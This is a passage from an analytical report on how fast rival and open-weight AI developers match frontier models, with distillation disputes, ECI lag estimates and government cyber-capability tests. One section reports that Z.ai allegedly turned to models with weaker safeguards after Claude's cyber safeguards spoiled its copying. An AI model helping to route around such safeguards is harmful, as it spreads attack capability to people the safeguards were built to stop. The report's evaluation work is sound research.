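| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says Z.ai used many of them to clean up text it had already collected. It also says Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own, and that Moonshot AI saved at least some of these for training.

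Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also said Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, according to Caixin Global (2026).

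Moonshot AI had already denied copying. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said in July that K3's improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The company says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the release, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance (李, 2026).

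After a White House official accused Kimi of copying from Anthropic, Randy Xia, a member of the Kimi team, wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot AI must have set a world record by developing a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But according to scaling01, Fable 5 came out on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is too short to build such a model from scratch, but it may be long enough to add another model's answers in the last stage of training. Xia's argument also doesn't address the earlier allegations, which concern older Claude models.

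China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

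Researchers outside China also doubted the claims about K3, saying in July that there was no evidence for them (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot AI had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

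The American companies hold the account records and the Chinese companies hold the training records, and both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's detailed counts make it likely that large-scale collection took place, but they can't show how much it improved the resulting models or how many months it saved their developers. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the effect of distillation from that of the Chinese companies' own research.

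It is also unclear whether distillation passes on dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 did much worse in tests of cyberattack skills than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Claude's safeguards block advanced cyberattack requests, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain few examples to learn from. But Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers it was trained on hardly mention them, because general reasoning skills carry over.

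Anthropic alleges that Z.ai first tried to copy cyber skills from Fable but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then allegedly turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Ruberry reports that Anthropic later warned that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If both accounts are correct, one developer's safeguards can delay a follower only as long as no other strong model is easier to copy.

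### GPT-3: seven months in private, two years in public

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 the year before, and its training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The paper described the design and the training data in some detail, but OpenAI did not release the weights.

In a 2022 study of how large language models spread, Ben Cottier found that DeepMind had built Gopher about seven months after GPT-3 was published but did not announce it until December 2021. Most developers of similar models reached GPT-3's level through their own research, changing the design as they went, rather than trying to copy it exactly.

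EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in July 2020, was the first to try to make an open version of GPT-3. It had little money and relied on donated computing power. It released models with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion in June 2021 and 20 billion in February 2022, but never one as large as GPT-3.

In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3, and shared the weights with researchers who applied for them. BLOOM followed in July, and anyone could download it. More than a thousand researchers took part in the BLOOM project, which used 384 graphics processors in a French public supercomputer for about three and a half months.

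Meta's engineers trained OPT-175B on 992 processors. Hardware kept failing, and they had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace over a hundred machines. Cottier identified the engineering skill needed to handle such problems, along with the cost of computing power, as a main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3. Still, the run took only about two of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Meta could have afforded to start earlier, so some of the delay was probably by choice.

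### AlphaFold 2: most of the way in seven months

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind presented its results on 30 November 2020 at CASP14, a contest for such programs, where AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of every other entry. Outsiders learned the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training method.

David Baker's team at the University of Washington used that outline to build RoseTTAFold, which they published on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. RoseTTAFold came close to the accuracy of DeepMind's system but did not match it. Epoch AI puts average accuracy on the contest's proteins at about 80 percent for RoseTTAFold and about 90 percent for DeepMind's system.

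Computing power was not much of an obstacle. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 graphics processors, using roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half as many as DeepMind used and less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 needed. Public databases already held the known protein structures to train on. The team mainly lacked the details of DeepMind's method. OpenFold, a reproduction by another academic group, matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy in mid-2022, when its developers could work from DeepMind's paper and code.

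### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that the model improved with more training and with more time to think, but didn't publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, with open weights and a paper explaining the training. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was roughly level with o1 in mathematics and programming. Cloutier and colleagues, using different benchmarks, found it 12.1 points behind. By their measure, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

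Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reasoning training to DeepSeek-V3, a strong general model it already had. Every major laboratory was publishing research on longer thinking by mid-2024, so DeepSeek may have begun before OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks.

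The later dispute is partly about whether DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's outputs. According to Caixin Global, the US agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation since late 2024 to make training data for R1. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They added that the web pages used to train V3 would have contained some AI-written text.

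Cloutier and colleagues see o1 as part of a trend. They divide recent AI history into three periods and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open-weight models took almost 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, eight and a half to match o1, and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose as the start of the AI agent period. The lag roughly halved each time. But they chose the periods, models and benchmarks after the fact, and if the last period starts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, its lag is six months.

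### What the industry figures would predict

Mansfield found that imitators in manufacturing took, on average, about 70 percent as long as the innovator to develop a product. If a rival starts work on the day a new AI capability becomes public, its lag should therefore be about 70 percent of the leader's development time. A reasonable range is 40 to 100 percent, which covers about half of Mansfield's cases.

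| Leader's development time | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | 8.4 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 7.2 months | 12.6 months | 18 months |

For a capability that took a year to develop, the predicted lag is about eight months, though five to twelve months is quite possible. If the follower starts four months before the announcement, the lag shrinks to four months.

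The three historical cases can serve as a rough check. Companies don't say when they began work on a capability, but the time since an obvious forerunner can be used as a substitute for the development time. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and AlphaFold 2 came 24 months after DeepMind presented the first AlphaFold. The forerunner of o1 was a paper OpenAI published in May 2023 on rewarding each correct step of a model's reasoning.

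| Breakthrough | Time since forerunner | Predicted lag (ratio 0.7) | First near match | First full match with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 months (OPT-175B) |
| AlphaFold 2 | 24 months | 17 months | 7 months (RoseTTAFold) | about 19 months (OpenFold) |
| o1 | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months (R1) | 8.5 months (R1 update) |

In all three cases, somebody came close well before the predicted date. Open versions that fully matched GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 came later than predicted, but the one that matched o1 came earlier. We can't establish a ratio for AI from three famous successes, especially with such crude starting dates, but they suggest that 0.7 is too high for a well-prepared rival that only needs to come close.

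AI capabilities are likely to be copied faster than manufactured products. AI developers don't need the pilot plants and factories that lengthened Mansfield's imitation times. Rivals use similar chips and read the same research, and once they have trained a model they can release it at almost no cost. They can also ask an existing AI product many questions and train their own model on the answers, whereas a chemical company that buys a rival's plastic can only analyse it.

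Other features slow followers down. Outsiders can't take apart a closed model as they could a machine, and even well-funded followers may not be able to buy enough advanced chips when governments restrict exports. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, so the 2.4 months in the first table are realistic only for a follower that, like DeepSeek in 2024, already has a strong model and needs only to add to it. A capability that depends on far more computing power than the follower owns could take much longer to reproduce than one would expect based on the industry ratio.

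All these lags start when the public learns of the capability, but the evaluation window starts earlier, when the developer first has it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If a future release took about as long, a predicted lag of eight months would mean a window of about 15 months, provided that no rival heard of the capability and started work before the release.

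## How far behind the frontier are followers now?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed model, by Raschka's count. Other analysts' estimates during 2026 ranged from five weeks to ten months, sometimes for the same model. They used different tests and defined a match differently. The lag also changes from month to month because new models arrive at intervals.

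### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers or another way to score them. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early ones are too easy for today's best models and the newest are too hard for older models. To compare models across years, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assumes that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty.

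As scaling01 explains, the ECI gives each model one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which means that two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

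The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

A model's score can change after its release because every new result changes the whole fit. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in Epoch AI's May data and 161.71 in September's. In July, Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that seven more benchmarks had joined the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a further change, meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. Comparisons are therefore safer when both scores come from the same edition of the index.

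### The race between leading companies

The seven-week median stay at the top is based on 17 changes of leader, starting in February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months, according to The Decoder.

A model can lose first place to its own successor. In eight of the 17 changes at the top in Epoch AI's September data, one OpenAI model replaced another. Companies held first place for a median of about 11 weeks at a time. OpenAI led for seven months in 2025, from o3 in April until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, and for another six months from December.

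Some of the changes may not be real. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77, but the 90 percent confidence intervals for these models extend about two or three points in each direction. The order also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but puts Fable 5.1 three points ahead in software engineering.

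Other companies were much further behind. For each one, the table shows the time between the release of its best model in the September data and the first release of a higher-scoring model.

| Company | Best model by 1 September 2026 | ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 4.4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 4.9 months |
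| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.18 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 5.9 months |

The scores are too close for the order to mean much, but all six companies were four to six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Despite its enormous computing resources, Google did no better than Moonshot AI, which releases its model weights publicly. This may reflect what Google had released more than what it could do, since Flash is its line of smaller, faster models. A few months later, its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

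### Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. The estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points. To get it, Epoch AI repeated the same steps for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
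2. Go back through the record of leading models and find the last day on which the leader was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. Count the days since then.

The average of these counts is the lag. To test whether a model is "significantly better" than an open-weight model, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample of its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and fits the whole index again each time. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up.

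This rule is generous, since an open-weight model that loses in 94 percent of the samples still counts as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew from four months to six. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier rises 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

The frontier might therefore have been no better than today's open-weight models as recently as four months ago, but six months ago is a better estimate of when it was actually at their level. It's also hard to say whether the lag really grew between the two studies, because the first covered almost three years and the second only five months.

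### Working out the lag of Kimi K2.6

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.60 points in Epoch AI's May data. The first model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45 points. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months.

The 90 percent interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.44 to 159.28. At the bottom of that range, the model would have been weaker than GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and the lag would have been 8.4 months. At the top, it would have beaten every model then available and had no lag.

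This range exaggerates the uncertainty. Most recent models had similarly lopsided intervals, extending much further above the score than below it. Gemini 3 Pro's, for instance, ran from 150.79 to 161.36. The upper part of the scale probably stretches in some of the random samples, which raises all these models' scores together without changing their order much. Epoch AI avoids the problem by comparing two models within the same sample.

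By September, more data had narrowed the intervals. Kimi K2.6 had 151.00 points, with an interval from 149.37 to 152.57, but the estimate of how far it trailed the frontier still depended on how one read that result.

| Assumption | Date the frontier passed Kimi K2.6 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Take the scores as they are | 18 November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 is at the bottom of its range | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 8.4 months |
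| Kimi K2.6 is at the top of its range | 18 November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 is as good as Gemini 3 Pro | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.3 months |
| Use a straight line through the leading models | about 31 August 2025 | 7.6 months |

The fourth row is closest to Epoch AI's rule. The intervals of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, so the two could be equally good, but GPT-5.2 Pro's interval lies entirely above Kimi K2.6's. The last row gives a longer lag because the straight line keeps rising between releases. It passed 151 points at the end of August, when the best available model was still GPT-5 with 150.

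### Releases come in jumps

The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Raschka's figure of 93 days for early December is for the same two models 29 days later. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the tests in the better-known Intelligence Index change between versions.

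If a new open-weight leader appears every *T* months and is *L* months behind when it comes out, the average lag over time is

*L* + *T*/2.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 about three months apart. If no other open-weight developer released a model in between, the average daily lag would be about six weeks longer than the lag at release, because the lag grows each day until the next release. A study that measures the lag only on release days will therefore tend to find a shorter lag than one that averages over the whole period.

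The lag at release has varied a lot. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which came out on 1 December 2026.

### The choice of index

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a lag of 3.4 months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored more than four points below GPT-5.4. The first model to score higher than GLM-5.2 on that index was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out almost seven months before it, so the lag was about twice as long as on the Artificial Analysis index.

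scaling01 attributes such differences to the way Artificial Analysis builds its index. Tests of AI agents and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the weighting, and the index doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is. It is a good guide to everyday usefulness, in scaling01's view, but a poor one to general capability. Open-weight developers have also put a lot of work into programming and agents, so an index that favours these areas will make them look closer to the frontier.

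The trend also differs between indexes. yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a vendor's blog post, fitted a straight line to similar data and half-jokingly forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on the Progress Index. Doubleword's post also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and found it steady at just under five months.

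Another approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months in this data, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

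### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model on similar ones. The answers may also end up in the training data by accident. The organisers of a private benchmark keep its questions secret.

In spring 2026, a comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks found very different lags for open-weight models:

- four to six months on public benchmarks
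- eight to ten months on private ones

The analysts set thresholds for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, each threshold that o1-preview was the first model to cross and DeepSeek-R1 the first open-weight model to cross counted as a lag of 4.3 months. This gave about 110 data points in all. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which contradicts the steady narrowing on the Artificial Analysis index.

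The most likely explanation for the difference is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI suspects this too, and warns that its estimate of four months may therefore be too low. But the private tests may overstate the lag for reasons that have little to do with the models' abilities.

One reason the true lag may be shorter than private tests suggest is the way the models are hosted. To keep their questions from leaking, organisers of private benchmarks often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through another company that promises not to keep any data. These companies sometimes make mistakes in setting up a model, which lower its scores slightly and are hard to notice. A skilled attacker would have a strong reason to find and fix these mistakes, and so might get better performance from the model than the tests measured.

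Closed developers have also had some advantages on private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles can only test closed models by sending the questions through the developers' services. If this access raised closed models' scores, those models would have crossed the thresholds too early.

The comparison required a lot of judgement because few benchmarks covered every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about whether a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first, and the analysts overruled some of them. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the difference between the two groups.

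The gap may be larger still on real work, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from. Results on new kinds of test are consistent with that. When Epoch AI asked models to reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to its research list *Open-weight models*. Even at the frontier, index scores are an imperfect guide to practical ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

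### The gap between the United States and China

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and no closed Chinese model scored higher than Kimi K3 in Epoch AI's September data. The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are therefore almost the same now. Both were about three months in December by Raschka's measure. American open-weight models were further back. Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

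China's lag is longer on the ECI. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. Those dates give the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. A straight line through each country's leading models gave a lag of about six months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same calculations gave only 1.2 to 1.6 months, and about three months with fitted curves.

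Epoch AI later raised Kimi K3's score by almost two points, to 157.33. The model still ranked between the same two OpenAI models, so the range didn't change, but it was now about halfway between them instead of close to the weaker one. This lowers the best single estimate from 5.3 months to 4.9.

The gap looked smaller in Moonshot AI's own announcement. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 reported benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, which Moonshot AI left out. Lambert, however, thought Kimi K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek-R1.

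Forecasts of whether China will catch up also depend on the index. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Such forecasts assume that every company keeps its recent pace, which is doubtful when a single release can move a country's trend. For instance, adding an estimated score for Claude Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's rate of progress from 18 to 25 ECI points a year.

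### Models the public never sees

All of these estimates leave out the time a company keeps a model private. Epoch AI can only include models with enough published results, which it gives as a second reason its estimate may be too low.

Counting the leader's private use before release can add months to the measured lead. Amazon's Ergo reached Claude Fable 5's level on Raschka's index on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5 came out. But scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was at least as capable as Fable 5, and Anthropic's staff had used an early version of it since 24 February. If that early version was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo reached this level 280 days after Anthropic first had it. The follower's private use doesn't need to be counted, because the time available for evaluation lasts until the follower's weights are public.

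### Models that run on a home computer

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, including science questions, general knowledge and users' votes (*Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*).

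More recent ECI scores suggest this still holds. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, has 35 billion parameters. Compressed in the same way, it would be 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card. It scored 145.03. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released 363 days earlier. Compression can reduce a model's abilities a little, so the version people run at home may be slightly further behind.

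This implies that people who own or can afford to rent a rack of servers may have a model that matches a new frontier ability about half a year after it first appears. Anyone with a good gaming computer may have one about six months after that.

### How long leading models kept their lead

The time available for testing and preparation depends on how long followers take to catch up, and there are now enough completed cases to measure this directly. The next table lists each closed model that took first place from o1 onwards and the first open-weight model to score higher, based on the scores in Epoch AI's September data.

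| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model above it | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 3.8 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8.4 months |
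| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 6.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 7.9 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.3 months |

The median lead is 7.2 months, considerably longer than the lags of three to five months in most headlines. Those lags are shorter because they are measured from the most recent closed model at the new open-weight model's level, but the same release also ends the leads of older, slightly weaker models. For example, Kimi K3 was five months behind GPT-5.3 Codex, but it was also the first open-weight model to pass Gemini 3 Pro, which had been available for almost eight months.

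These figures are rough. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5's score 13 days before Kimi K2.6 did, so counting it would shorten the gap in two rows by 13 days. The table dates Kimi K3 from its announcement, and using the promised release date of its weights would add about two weeks. An error of one or two points in a score could also move a match to an earlier or later model.

Three more closed models had taken the lead by September, and no open-weight model had matched any of them. The oldest, GPT-5.4 Pro, had been out for almost six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index. If it also passed Fable 5 on the ECI in November, open-weight models took about eight months to catch up with GPT-5.4 Pro, six with GPT-5.5 Pro and five with Fable 5.

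In other industries, Mansfield found that imitators took on average 0.7 times as long as the original developer. At that ratio, a follower would need about eight months to match a capability that took a year to develop, and about four months to match one that took six. The observed catch-up times are in the same range, from about four to nine months, and the median of 7.2 months would correspond to a development time of about ten months. AI companies don't publish their development times, so this only suggests that the ratio is plausible for AI. A model can also match a rival's overall score with a different mix of strengths, and the match would probably have come later on private benchmarks.

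## How long do leads last in dangerous capabilities?

Two models with the same overall score can differ widely in a single dangerous skill, so several organisations test these skills separately. Cybersecurity has by far the best data. Estimates published between July and October 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills. Much less data is available on biological weapons and AI research skills.

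Cyber skill includes several abilities, among them finding a flaw in a piece of software and building an exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of a known flaw. Attacking a whole company network usually takes both, plus the ability to carry out dozens of steps in a workable order. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against confusing finding flaws with exploiting them, because models were good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them.

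### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

For its July 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years of experience, and eight suited experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

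Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it came out. The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the time, and V4-Pro was further behind on the range.

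AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has only a few of them and because it is hard to tell why a model stalls partway through one. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)), and a model six to ten months ahead can complete tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long.

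The true ratio was probably larger by June 2026, because two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had far exceeded the trend. AISI measured the lag from the earlier Opus 4.6, so its figure doesn't show how long open-weight models would need to match those two.

The open-weight models were also cheaper, at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
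|---|---|---|
| One long run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

One range run with Opus costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra runs don't help if V4-Pro always stalls at the same step, but they could make up for a low success rate on tasks it sometimes solves.

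AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so good results there don't show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

A second government body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result using different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, again a lag of about four months. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in overall ability, at least on CAISI's tests.

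### Kimi K3: a wide gap but an ordinary lag

The British and American bodies then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot AI published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the best closed models but better than GLM-5.2.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. It awards partial credit for each stage of building an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The last stage lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

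On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

The difference between 17 and 28.5 steps is a poor measure of how far Kimi K3 lagged in time. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April, the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Kimi K3 was therefore slightly above where the frontier had been five months earlier, which is close to its lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the general ECI. The gap in steps was so wide because closed models had improved unusually fast in the meantime.

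The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot AI's hosting arrangements limited the tests the two bodies could run, and they based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

### The first completions of "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is useful for measuring leads because models either complete it or don't, and AISI has published the results for each new leader. Mythos Preview completed it first, in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 was second, in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 followed in July.

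| Model | Date in 2026 | Complete runs | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 7 April (announced) | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 30 April (AISI's results) | 2 of 10 | 23 days |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 16 July (announced) | 1 of 10 | 100 days |

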